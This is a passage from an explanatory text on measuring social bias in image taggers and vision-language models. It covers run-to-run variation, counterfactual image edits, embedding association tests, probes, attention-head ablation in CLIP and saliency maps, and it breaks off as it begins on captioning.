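Training usually starts from random numbers and takes the images in random order, so training the same model twice gives two slightly different models. They may be equally accurate but make different mistakes. The medical tagger makes 140 errors on 1,000 photographs. If the developer trained it again, the new version might miss 30 female and 60 male doctors and wrongly tag 20 other women and 30 other men. It would still make 140 errors, but it would find 85% of the doctors in each group, so the 15-point gap would disappear.

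Wang and Russakovsky looked for this effect in 2021. They trained three kinds of network five times each to label photographs of celebrities as "young" or as having a "big nose". The networks ranked consistently across runs on average precision, a measure of accuracy. But their intervals overlapped too much to show which was fairer on either of two measures, the gap in false positive rates between men and women and the amplification of bias. The researchers suggest that this is because networks are trained for accuracy, and many equally accurate solutions make their errors on different people.

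When Wang and Russakovsky varied how strongly gender and the label went together in the training images, the differences in bias amplification were large enough to see despite the variation between runs. But a small improvement from a new method could easily be luck if its developers trained each model only once. Wang and Russakovsky surveyed 48 fairness papers from leading machine learning conferences and found that 25 reported fairness results without error bars.

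Outside auditors usually can't retrain a commercial tagger, so they can't measure how much the result would change with another training run. The bootstrap only estimates how much the result depends on the test photographs. The audit therefore applies only to the version tested, and the gap may change when the company retrains the model, even if nobody has tried to make it fairer.

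## Changing one feature of an image and comparing the tags

Adjusting for a confounder works only if someone has recorded it. A perturbation test avoids much of this problem by changing one feature of a picture, keeping the rest as constant as possible and running the tagger on both versions. If the tagger applies "doctor" to a woman in a white coat but not to the same picture with a man's face, the coat, pose and lighting can't explain the difference. When the feature is irrelevant to the tag, the test also needs no ground truth, because the right answer is the same for both versions.

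### Flips and average changes

Researchers summarize the results in two ways. If x is the original image, x′ is the counterfactual image and s is the tagger's score, then

flip rate = share of pairs in which the tag changes

average effect = average of s(x′) − s(x)

Suppose the medical tagger applies "doctor" to any photograph that scores above 0.5, and it tags 150 of its 200 photographs of female doctors. Someone then edits all 200 so that each person looks like a man. Scores fall from 0.6 to 0.4 in 30 of the tagged photographs, which lose the tag, and rise from 0.4 to 0.6 in 30 of the untagged ones, which gain it. The other scores stay the same. The average effect is zero and the tagger still finds 75% of the doctors, but the tag changed in 60 of the 200 photographs, a flip rate of 30%. The tagger might be more likely to apply the tag to men in operating theatres and to women on children's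 wards, and this would not be visible in the average.

*Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2019) defines a measure of how often a classification changes when one feature of an image is changed. Because the measure is a signed average, changes in opposite directions cancel out, so the paper also counts the changes in each direction separately.

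The flip rate can also miss changes in scores. If an edit lowers every score by 0.05 and none crosses the threshold, the flip rate is zero, but a customer with a different threshold might see many tags disappear. Some flips may have little to do with the edited feature, because editing software can slightly disturb the whole picture and push a borderline score over the threshold. It helps to compare the results with those of an edit that shouldn't matter. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) reports that a classifier for "attractive" was biased with respect to pale skin but not with respect to wearing a necklace.

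### Making the pairs

Some methods need no image generator. Katzman and colleagues cite researchers who retook photographs with props such as wigs, and others who matched existing photographs, such as similarly composed pictures of male and female chief executives. Masking removes a feature without replacing it, as in the COCO experiments that hid people.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
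|---|---|---|
| Matched photographs | Both pictures are real | The two people differ in many ways |
| Props | The same person appears in both | Few features can change this way |
| Masking | Simple, and works on any photograph | Leaves a picture unlike those the tagger usually processes |
| Generated faces | Many combinations of features, in any number | Changing one feature can change others |
| Edited photographs | Keeps a real scene | The editor may alter more than it should |

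Denton and colleagues generated faces with a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator turns a list of random numbers, z, into a picture. They took photographs labelled as having or lacking a feature, such as a beard, and estimated the z that would produce each one. They then found the direction d that best separated the lists for photographs with the feature from the lists for those without it. Moving z along d gradually adds or removes the feature in the generated picture.

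One study tried this on a classifier that detects smiles. Changing a face's apparent youth, makeup or stubble changed some predictions even though the mouth looked almost the same. However, the makeup edit also altered hair and sometimes beards, because these features go together in the training photographs.

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, reduced this problem by removing from each direction the part it shared with the others. Before the correction, shortening a person's hair also made the face look more masculine.

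Newer studies mostly use diffusion models, which create an image by removing random noise step by step, guided by a text. *SocialCounterfactuals* (2023) generates sets of images from captions that differ only in the words for attributes such as race and gender. In a preliminary test with 16,000 images, it varied race, gender and physical characteristics together and measured which groups CLIP placed among its top 60 search results. It used MaxSkew, the logarithm of the most over-represented group's share of the results divided by its expected share. MaxSkew was 0.693 when all three attributes varied, which means that group appeared about twice as often as expected. For pairs of attributes it was 0.567 to 0.59, or about 1.8 times as often. The paper interprets the higher value for three attributes as greater bias, but part of the increase may come from comparing more groups.

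### Skin tone or hair length

The best argument for perturbation tests is that they can separate features that occur together in existing photographs. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers and ran them on a copy of Buolamwini and Gebru's set of parliamentary portraits. Both did much worse on darker-skinned women, as the commercial services had. But almost none of the lighter-skinned women had short hair, so it was hard to separate the effect of skin tone from that of hair length.

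The researchers then generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, one for each combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated each feature of each face, and the researchers grouped the faces by these ratings rather than by the generator's settings. After removing faces that looked fake, ambiguous or too young, they had 5,335 left.

On these faces, skin tone had a negligible effect on errors once the analysis accounted for the other features. Hair length, facial hair, makeup, age and gender all affected errors, and women with short hair had more errors than women with longer hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that a developer should add training photographs of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races. A developer who had only the portraits would have reason to add darker-skinned women instead.

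The experiment doesn't overturn the original audit. It didn't include the commercial services, and a classifier that fails on short hair still fails darker-skinned women more often if more of them have short hair. The generator also tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman. The researchers noticed this only after collecting the ratings, so they couldn't adjust for it. The earrings may have helped the classifiers classify darker-skinned women correctly, which could have hidden a real effect of skin tone.

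Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, extended the approach to expression, lighting and pose. They generated 18,000 faces from 100 starting faces, showing each in six combinations of race and gender with 30 variations of each combination. They then measured how closely CLIP matched the faces to descriptions such as "a photo of a friendly person".

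Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and the effects of lighting and age didn't differ significantly, so both smiling and lighting could confound comparisons of found photographs. Scores also varied more between different faces in the same group than between versions of one face with the race or gender changed, so audits with only a few faces per group are especially unreliable.

### Editing real photographs

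In a newer experiment, *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 48 real photographs of people in six occupations. They used Google's Nano Banana Pro to give each person ten different faces, one for each combination of five races and two genders, and told it to keep the clothes, pose and background the same. This produced 480 images.

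Researchers showed models two versions of the same photograph and asked which person earned more, which was better educated and which they would feel more comfortable approaching. The answers were guesses that no face can support, not ordinary tags. The researchers asked each question twice, reversing the order of the pictures the second time, and discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer.

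The models tended to choose men as the higher earners and women as safer to approach. On income, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same group almost every time in 79% of the 45 group pairings, and GPT-5 did so in 71%. On safety, Gemini did so in only 3% and GPT-5 in 7%. A forced choice can make a slight but consistent preference look absolute, so these figures measure how consistent the preferences were, not how strong.

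Chen and colleagues also asked models to choose a salary band or education level for one person at a time. They compared Gemini's answers on the edited images with its answers on VisBias, an earlier benchmark of found photographs. The measure is zero when a group gets the same mix of answers as everyone together:

| Group | Salary, found photographs | Salary, edited faces | Education, found photographs | Education, edited faces |
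|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.5 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Men | 11.7 | 4.7 | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| White | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Black | 19.4 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Asian | 12.6 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 2.1 |
| Latino | 11.5 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Middle Eastern | 25.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Clothes and settings probably caused much of the difference in salary guesses on the found photographs. For education, though, controlling the scene made the differences larger for three of the five racial groups, so the surroundings can also hide an effect. The benchmarks contain different photographs, so comparing them can't show exactly how much the surroundings contributed.

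### Faulty edits and how researchers catch them

An edit that changes too much can make a fair tagger look biased. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) tested three open image editors on 1,680 portrait edits each and found that they changed the person's apparent race in 8.0% to 13.4% of edits. Such errors are worse for an audit when they affect some groups more than others. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) reports that editors made more unrequested changes to men, especially dark-skinned men. A tagger's results for these men would then change more often, even if it responded to each unrequested change in the same way for everyone.

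Researchers usually have people check the edited images. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed the apparent sex of people in two standard sets of face photographs, CelebA and LFW. Five annotators judged whether each edit had changed features such as the jawline and facial hair correctly and left the rest alone. Only 230 of 720 CelebA pairs and 144 of 632 LFW pairs got at least three favourable votes. Discarding so many pairs leaves better edits, but the remaining faces may be the easiest to edit rather than a representative sample of people.

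Five new annotators then judged that sex had changed as intended in 96.5% of the remaining CelebA pairs, and that blond hair, grey hair and smiling had stayed the same in 96.0% of cases on average. The output of a classifier for "blond hair" still changed on 10.3% of the pairs, though some of those changes may have been correct because the editor had recoloured the hair.

Chen and colleagues found that 97.9% of their edited images showed the intended race and gender. They also checked for changes in expression and for faces that no longer matched the body. When they used other editors, they found similar patterns in the salary and education answers. They still describe their results as disparities under one editing method, because an edit may also change how old a person looks.

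Another worry is that generated faces may not resemble real photographs. Hausladen and colleagues used faces from *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023), which collected 555,000 human annotations. Nine people rated each attribute of each face, and the average ratings suggested that the edits worked equally well across groups. Hausladen and colleagues also found that six common bias measures gave similar results on these faces and on two collections of real photographs. This shows that the generated faces are broadly realistic, but similar averages don't prove that each edit changed only one thing. The researchers also found small differences in brightness between the groups.

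### Fewer flips, larger gaps

A tagger can pass a perturbation test and still treat groups unequally. Jung and colleagues trained a "blond hair" classifier with a penalty for treating the two versions of a face differently:

| Training | Flips when apparent sex changes | Flips when hair length changes | Largest error-rate gap between the sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 15.3% | 47.1 points |
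| With the penalty | 2.5% | 20.4% | 51.0 points |
| With the penalty and a second correction | 4.4% | 10.9% | 13.2 points |

The penalty removed three-quarters of the flips, but the gap in error rates grew slightly. Jung and colleagues explain that the classifier had shifted from relying on facial features to relying on hair length, which differs between men and women but which the edit was meant to leave unchanged. Their second correction trained the classifier to imitate an ordinary model's average output for the two versions of each face. This reduced both its reliance on hair length and the gap in error rates, but accuracy fell from 95.5% to 93.1%.

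They also proved that if a classifier ignores the edited features completely, its sensitivity to correlated features such as hair length sets an upper limit on the remaining gap. So a low flip rate is good evidence of equal treatment only if the edit covers the features the tagger uses to distinguish the groups.

### Whether a group can change on its own

Changing a person's sex in an image while leaving their hair length alone assumes that hair length is separate from sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) reject this kind of assumption in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*. Causal tests of discrimination treat sex as a trait that a researcher could change while everything else kept its meaning. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status.

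They use Catholicism as an analogy. Attending Mass and believing in the resurrection help make Catholicism what it is, rather than being separate effects of it. If all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing, so a researcher couldn't measure the effect of Catholicism with its practices held constant. Image tests that cover religion, such as the one in *Probing Intersectional Biases in Vision-Language Models with Counterfactual Examples* (2023), have the same difficulty because a photograph usually shows someone's religion through dress or objects, if at all.

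Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also make the moral argument that a test which treats sex as a bodily trait with no social meaning leaves out what makes sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. In their example, an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is being irrational, but this isn't like sex discrimination, because earlobes don't affect what society expects of people.

Better editing software wouldn't answer this objection. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, an earlier article by Kohler-Hausmann, is named after a comedian who played a white man in a television sketch. It accepts that researchers can get around the practical difficulty of changing someone's race, but argues that the causal model has to define race too narrowly. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly concludes that social categories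 often don't allow a suitable counterfactual change.

One reply is that these tests change a visible cue, not the group itself. Denton and colleagues write that a beard may go with a social group but neither constitutes it nor follows from it, and they chose not to edit faces using CelebA's "male" label. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) defends the same idea for job applications. When researchers send employers identical CVs under stereotypically Black or white names, they change a signal of race, and they can detect discrimination without settling what race is. Weinberger accepts that deciding what counts as a signal of race takes social and moral judgement.

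Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, respond that people don't perceive race as an isolated cue. Their example is a woman who mutters and waves a stick in a society that believes in witches. If she has warts and a pointed hat, onlookers see a witch casting a spell; otherwise they see a woman talking to herself. The warts and hat change what the same movement means to them. A researcher could study the effect of hats and warts alone, but that wouldn't be a study of how people perceive witches.

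For image taggers, the reply is right on a narrow point. If changing only a face changes the tag from "doctor" to "nurse", the tagger has responded to the face, however race or gender is defined, and a face is not evidence of someone's job. The objection is stronger when the test finds no change in tags. A tagger that ignored faces but rarely applied "doctor" to people with braids or headscarves would pass a face-only test. An auditor could edit the face alone, then the face together with hair and headwear, and report how often the tag changes in each case, but someone would still have to justify the choice of features in the second edit.

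## Testing a model's internal representations

A perturbation test detects responses only to the features that someone thought to edit. Researchers with access to the model itself can instead examine its embeddings, for example to check whether pictures of men lie closer to pictures of offices than pictures of women do. They can do this even before anyone has adapted the model for tagging. It is harder to determine whether a pattern in the embeddings affects the tags.

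### Cosine similarity

Most of these tests measure closeness with cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line is the inner product of the two lists. If list a is drawn as an arrow, |a| is the arrow's length, which is the square root of the sum of the list's squared entries. Dividing by the lengths makes the result depend only on the arrows' directions. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the inner product is 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), the similarity is 1, even though the second arrow is twice as long.

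Typical similarity values differ greatly between models. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) reports average similarities of 0.12 to 0.18 between pictures and words in a version of CLIP, and of 0.97 to 0.99 between short texts in the smallest GPT-2 language model. A single similarity therefore means little by itself, so the tests compare similarities within one model.

### From reaction times to embeddings

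The comparison comes from the Implicit Association Test, a psychology test introduced in 1998 in which people sort words or pictures into paired categories as fast as they can. If someone sorts faster when flowers are paired with pleasant things than when insects are, psychologists infer that the person associates flowers with pleasantness. In 2017 Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan replaced the reaction times with cosine similarities between word embeddings. Steed and Caliskan (2021), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, applied the same method to image embeddings and called it the Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT).

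The test needs four sets of pictures. Two show the groups, such as men and women, and two show attributes, such as career and family. Each picture of a person gets an association score:

s = average similarity to the career pictures − average similarity to the family pictures

The effect size then compares the groups:

d = (average s for men − average s for women) / standard deviation of s over all the men and women

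Suppose two pictures of men score 0.3 and 0.1, and two of women score −0.1 and −0.3. The averages are 0.2 and −0.2, a difference of 0.4. The sample standard deviation of the four scores is 0.258, so the effect size d is 0.4/0.258 = 1.55. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

The p-value comes from a permutation test. A computer divides the same four pictures into two pairs in every possible way and counts how many divisions give a difference at least as large as the real one. There are six ways to choose which two pictures count as the men. Only the real one gives 0.4, so p is 1/6, or 17%. No set of four scores can do better, so a test with two pictures per group can never reach significance. With three per group the smallest possible p is 1/20, and with six it is 1/924. (Steed and Caliskan's printed formula counts only strictly larger differences,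 which would make p zero in this example.)

If we divide all four scores by 100, d is still 1.55, because the difference and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor. The effect size measures how cleanly the two groups separate, regardless of the size of the gap. It can't exceed 2, and it approaches 2 only when the groups hardly overlap. Wolfe and colleagues give a real example from a set of word embeddings. Words for mathematics had an average similarity of 0.10 with male words and 0.09 with female words, while words for the arts had 0.23 and 0.24. Those differences of about 0.01 produced a d of 1.05.

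### What the image test found

Steed and Caliskan tested iGPT, which learns by predicting the next pixel in a picture, and SimCLRv2, which learns to match differently cropped, coloured and blurred versions of the same picture. Both had learned from unlabelled ImageNet photographs, so any association had to come from the pictures.

The researchers repeated 15 tests that psychologists had run on people, and counted a result as significant if p was below 0.1. Eight of the 15 were significant in at least one model. If the models had none of the associations being tested, about three would have been significant by chance.

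| Association tested | Pictures per group | iGPT | SimCLRv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant things, insects with unpleasant | 35 | 0.34 (p = 0.07) | 1.69 (p < 0.001) |
| Men with career, women with family | 40 | 0.62 (p < 0.01) | 0.74 (p < 0.001) |
| Men with science, women with liberal arts | 40 | 0.44 (p = 0.02) | −0.10 (p = 0.67) |
| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 6 | 0.86 (p = 0.07) | 1.38 (p < 0.01) |
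| Light skin with pleasant things, dark skin with unpleasant | 7 | 1.26 (p < 0.01) | −0.19 (p = 0.71) |
| Thin people with pleasant things, fat people with unpleasant | 10 | 1.67 (p < 0.001) | −0.30 (p = 0.74) |
| White people with pleasant things, Black people with unpleasant | 6 | −0.62 (p = 0.85) | −0.57 (p = 0.83) |

In the last row, both models leaned towards associating Black people with pleasant things, but neither result was close to significant. When Steed and Caliskan used 40 pictures per group from a web search instead of the six from the human test, iGPT's score became 1.16 in favour of white people, with p below 0.001. The larger set is better evidence, but it isn't clear whether the score changed because there were more pictures or because they were different ones.

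The two models' results also differed on skin tone and weight, although both had been trained on the same photographs. Even one model can give conflicting results at different layers. Steed and Caliskan took iGPT's embeddings from a middle layer, where they are most useful for recognizing objects. At the final layer, which predicts pixels, the weapons score was −1.64, a strong link in the opposite direction. The test is one-sided and counts only associations in the expected direction, so the p-value was 1.00, and someone who read only the p-values would miss the reversed link.

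To check for false positives, the researchers randomly divided the pictures from the flower test 1,000 times. Of the resulting tests, 10.3% were significant at the 10% level and 1.2% at the 1% level, almost exactly the rates expected by chance. This is good evidence that the p-values account for chance correctly, but the check can't detect confounders, because a random division spreads them evenly across the sets.

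Confounders are a serious problem here because researchers must choose pictures to stand for abstract ideas. A Google search for "pleasantness" mostly returned cartoons and pictures of the word. Steed and Caliskan instead searched for words that people had rated as easy to picture and very pleasant or unpleasant, such as "rainbow" and "sunset" or "morgue" and "coffin". They preferred plain backgrounds and chose only family pictures with equal numbers of men and women. But pictures of sunsets and beaches are probably brighter than pictures of morgues and coffins, so the test of light and dark skin might partly measure brightness, especially in a model that learned by predicting pixels.

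The choice of pictures of people matters as much. The effect size (d) for iGPT's link between men and science was 0.44 with pictures from ordinary searches and 0.00 with a set containing equal numbers of Black and white people. Steed and Caliskan accept that a positive result applies only to the pictures in the test unless those pictures represent the groups well.

### Comparing pictures with words

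CLIP puts images and texts in the same space, so researchers can compare a photograph of a face directly with the word "happy". In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 tests on 131 versions of CLIP. Some tests used only pictures, some used only text, and the rest used both. For the pleasant and unpleasant sets, the researchers chose pictures and words that people had rated.

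Of the 3,406 results, 79% were in the direction expected from studies of people. Flowers and musical instruments were strongly associated with pleasantness in every version of the test. The results for race, gender and age were weaker and varied more. The age result even changed direction, with older people more closely associated with pleasantness in pictures and younger people in text. One possible reason is that the text tests represent older people partly by old-fashioned names, which may be too rare in the training data for CLIP to learn much about.

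A model's training data predicted its scores best. The number of parameters, the design of the network and the number of training images had no significant effect. Models trained on data selected by a neural network had a d about 0.61 higher than models trained on CC12M, a dataset whose creators replaced people's names with a generic word for a person.

Part of that increase may come from models learning that people like flowers, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the selected data made them more prejudiced. The regression combined tests about people with tests about flowers and instruments, and models that performed better on ordinary image tasks also had stronger associations for flowers and instruments.

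### Which association drives the score

A model with a positive score on a race test may link white faces with pleasant words, Black faces with unpleasant words, both, or neither. If we add 0.4 to every score in the example with four pictures, d stays at 1.55, but the women's scores become 0.3 and 0.1. Their pictures now lie closer to career than to family, as the men's do.

Wolfe and colleagues designed the multilevel embedding association test (ML-EAT) to distinguish such cases. Its first level reports the usual effect size, d. The second reports a separate effect size for each group, which shows whether that group lies closer to one set of words or the other. The third reports the average similarities. They ran the test on CLIP with pictures from Steed and Caliskan's study, first using single words and then inserting each word into the phrase "a picture that brings to mind…".

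| Test | Words used | d | First group alone | Second group alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant or unpleasant | Single words | 1.88 | 0.87 | −1.03 |
| | In the phrase | 1.84 | 1.04 | −0.74 |
| White and Black people, pleasant or unpleasant | Single words | 1.05 | −1.27 | −1.40 |
| | In the phrase | −1.20 | −0.94 | −0.87 |
| Men and women, career or family | Single words | 0.46 | 1.66 | 1.54 |
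| | In the phrase | 0.29 | 1.25 | 1.09 |

Only flowers and insects fit the intuitive reading. Pictures of both white and Black people lay closer to the unpleasant words, and pictures of both men and women lay closer to career words. The race score was positive because the lean towards unpleasant words was slightly stronger for Black people. With the phrase added, the lean became slightly stronger for white people, and d went from strongly positive to strongly negative.

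The third level shows how small these differences were. With single words, pictures of white people had an average similarity of 0.16 with pleasant words and 0.18 with unpleasant ones. For Black people, the figures were 0.14 and 0.16. The gap is 0.02 for both groups, so the difference behind the d of 1.05 is too small to appear when the figures are rounded to two decimals. Both groups may be closer to the unpleasant words because that list includes "divorce" and "prison", which probably appear more often in captions of people than "rainbow" and "diamond" from the pleasant list, rather than because of hostility to anyone.

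An auditor who tried only one wording would have reported a large and significant racial bias, in a direction that depended on the wording. The second and third levels reveal that instability, but they provide no way to tell which wording is right.

### Whether the scores predict behaviour

A CLIP-style tagger chooses tags by the cosine similarity of embeddings, so Wolfe and colleagues argue that a bias in those similarities must carry over when the model classifies images without further training. But the effect size, d, leaves out information that affects which tags are chosen. Suppose a tagger gives each of the four pictures in the example whichever tag is nearer, "career" or "family". With the original scores, it tags both men "career" and both women "family". Adding 0.4 to every score makes it tag all four people "career", but d stays at 1.55.

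The strongest evidence that scores predict behaviour comes from *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025), which tested two versions of CLIP and the related model BLIP-2. In one experiment, the researchers took 6,000 images of faces, 1,000 for each of six combinations of race and gender, and scored how much closer each lay to 25 very pleasant words than to 25 very unpleasant ones. The model then retrieved the 500 best matches for each face from about 20,000 sentences such as "This is the word happy". People had rated the words for pleasantness, so the researchers could average the ratings of the words in the retrieved sentences.

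Faces with more positive scores retrieved more pleasant words. The rank correlation (1 means the two orderings agree perfectly) averaged 0.81 in this experiment and 0.83 over all 114 analyses in the study.

The two measures have a lot in common, though, because both depend on which words lie near the same image embedding. A face close to the most pleasant words will usually retrieve pleasant words. Ghate and colleagues reply that the relationship isn't trivial, because its strength varied between groups. In an experiment that retrieved pictures from text, BLIP-2's correlation was only about 0.5 for Asian men and for Black men. But each correlation compares items *within* a group, so it doesn't show that a model with a larger gap between groups on the embedding test treats those groups more differently in use.

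Further training seems to weaken the link. In *Evaluating Bias and Fairness in Gender-Neutral Pretrained Vision-and-Language Models*, Cabello, Bugliarello and colleagues (2023) measured bias in three families of models before and after training them for tasks such as answering questions about pictures. To measure bias before this training, they hid the gendered words in a caption and had the model predict them from the picture and the remaining words, so this wasn't an embedding test. They also trained each model for an extra round on captions with gender-neutral words, such as "A person walking their dog".

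The neutral captions changed the models' bias before the final training, but had no consistent effect afterwards. On one set of questions, bias amplification fell in a version of ALBEF and rose in BLIP. Cabello and colleagues conclude that bias before the final training is independent of bias after it. Most of their results come from single training runs, so random variation could hide a real relationship. The extra round did narrow the accuracy gap between groups for most models on one of the question sets and on image search, a benefit that the bias measure did not capture.

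*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites a similar finding from research on language models. A 2021 comparison of hundreds of trained models found no reliable correlation between bias in their embeddings and bias in their applications.

These results are compatible if embeddings predict behaviour mainly when a model uses them unchanged. Association tests would then be more informative about a CLIP-style tagger than about a fixed-list tagger whose developer has retrained the backbone on labelled photographs. Even with unchanged embeddings, a test can miss a bias if it measures the wrong association. iGPT's final layer, which it uses to generate pictures, showed significant bias on only two of the 15 tests, none of which measured sexualization. But when Steed and Caliskan gave iGPT ten cropped faces and had it draw the rest of each person eight times, it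 drew 52.5% of the women in a bikini or low-cut top and 42.5% of the men in suits or other work clothes.

### Probes, and the difference between encoding and using

A probe tests whether an embedding reveals a person's group. The researcher leaves the model unchanged, computes embeddings for photographs with group labels and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the embedding. If the probe is right about 95% of new photographs, half of them of men and half of women, the embeddings clearly carry information about gender. If it is right about 50%, this probe found nothing, though a more complex one might. (Leakage applies the same idea to a model's output tags.)

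The final check must use photographs that are new to the probe. An embedding in SimCLRv2 has 2,048 numbers, which is enough for a linear probe to sort 1,000 training photographs perfectly even if their labels are random.

Models can encode a group without receiving group labels. In *Feature and Label Embedding Spaces Matter in Addressing Image Classifier Bias*, Thong and Snoek (2021) used pictures of ten kinds of object, some mostly in colour and others mostly in grey. They trained an ordinary classifier to name the objects. For each object, they then subtracted the average embedding of the grey pictures from that of the colour pictures. The ten differences pointed largely in one direction, so the model had learned something like a general "colour" direction. The same calculation works for gender in photographs of people, although gender is a much less tidy feature.

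Neither method shows that the model *uses* the information. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, the first for whether the person looks like a man and the second for whether they wear a white coat. A tagger scores "doctor" by multiplying each number by a weight and adding the results. With weights of (0, 1), it gives men and women in white coats the same score. With weights of (0.5, 1), looking like a man raises the score. A probe would predict gender perfectly in both cases, because the embeddings are the same.

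A model that helps people search for "woman in a red coat" has to represent gender internally, so encoding gender isn't necessarily a fault. It becomes a concern if gender affects tags such as "doctor". Researchers can test this by changing the gender information inside the model and seeing whether the tags change.

In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) used 25,416 FACET photographs of people in 42 occupations to look for the parts of CLIP that contribute to demographic bias. Their version of CLIP has 384 attention heads, components that each combine information from different parts of the image. The researchers chose four heads whose output was closer to phrases such as "female person" than to the names of occupations. They then replaced each head's output with its average over all the photographs, which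 removed any information specific to the person in the picture from that output.

| Photographs of doctors | Labelled "doctor" | Labelled "nurse" |
|---|---|---|
| Women, original model | 13.4% | 78.2% |
| Women, four heads replaced | 29.6% | 55.3% |
| Men, original model | 37.2% | 39.4% |
| Men, four heads replaced | 38.3% | 36.7% |

The change helped women and barely affected men, which is good evidence that the model had been using gender to choose between "doctor" and "nurse". Replacing random heads from the same layers had almost no effect on the overall link between gender and predicted occupation.

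Across all occupations with a significant gender difference, the link between gender and occupation weakened only from 0.381 to 0.362 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points because the model had been identifying many of them correctly by relying on gender. Yasser and colleagues also chose the cut-offs for selecting heads by their effect on the same photographs, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones.

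They repeated the procedure for age and found three heads that seemed to encode it. The original model recognized 89.3% of young guards and 44.8% of older ones. Replacing the three heads did not change the figure for older guards, though it was based on only 29 people. The heads may encode age without contributing to the error, or the model may spread its information about age over many other heads. An auditor who had stopped after finding the three heads would have attributed the age bias to the wrong part of the model.

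### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of a picture that most influenced a particular output. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, builds this map from the model's internal feature detectors, each of which responds more strongly in some parts of the picture than in others. For a word such as "woman", it calculates how much the word's score would rise if each detector responded more strongly. It then adds up the detectors' responses, weighted by those amounts, to produce a coarse heat map.

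Hendricks, Burns and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, used such maps to check whether captioning models, which describe pictures in sentences, look at the person when they name a gender. They scored the maps with the "pointing game". If the hottest point falls on the person, it counts as a hit, and the score is the share of hits:

pointing score = maps whose hottest point is on the person / all maps

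The researchers compared the models with points chosen at random, which matters because people often fill much of a photograph. If a person takes up 40% of the picture, a random point will land on them 40% of the time.

Equalizer, the researchers' own model, scored best. They had trained it to have low confidence about gender when the person was hidden. In one photograph of a woman with a dog, the other models relied on the dog and wrote "man". In a photograph of a man, every model correctly wrote "man", but only Equalizer relied on the part of the image that showed him. A test of error rates would have rated all the models equally on the second photograph. When models relied on an object instead of the person, umbrellas, benches and suitcases were more common for women than for men.

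A hit is weaker evidence than it seems, because it shows which part of the image influenced the model's output but not which feature the model used there. A model that labels everyone with short hair a man will base its label on the person every time. The score also depends only on the hottest point in the map. If that point is on a man's shoulder and the next hottest is on his snowboard, the map counts as a hit even if the snowboard mattered almost as much. Because the maps are coarse, heat from an object in someone's hands can also spill onto the person.

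To treat the models equally, Hendricks and colleagues gave every model the same human-written captions and drew the maps for "man" and "woman" in those captions. This further complicates the comparison, because the maps show which parts of the image support the correct word, even when the model would have chosen the other one.

Different mapping methods can also disagree, and a map may look convincing just because it follows the outlines in the picture. Hendricks and colleagues used a second kind of map to avoid relying on one method. Another check is to replace the model's learned weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the model learned. A more direct test is to mask the snowboard and see whether the word "man" disappears.

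The pointing game also requires agreement on which part of the image should support a label. For "woman" that is the person, but for "doctor" a stethoscope is reasonable evidence and a jawline isn't. Both are on the person, so a hit on the person doesn't show which one the model relied on.

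## The same measures in other vision tasks

A tagger either applies a tag or doesn't, which makes its results easy to count by group. Other vision systems produce sentences, rankings, boxes around people, similarity scores or new pictures. Researchers have applied the same measures to these systems, but each time they had to decide again what to count and what to compare it with.

### Captioning

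A captioning model describes a picture in a sentence. Counting how often particular words occur with each gender works badly for captions, because the count treats "cooking" and "making dinner" as unrelated and ignores the "not" in "a man is not cooking". *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022) instead adapts leakage, which measures how well an attacker can guess a person's gender from a model's output.

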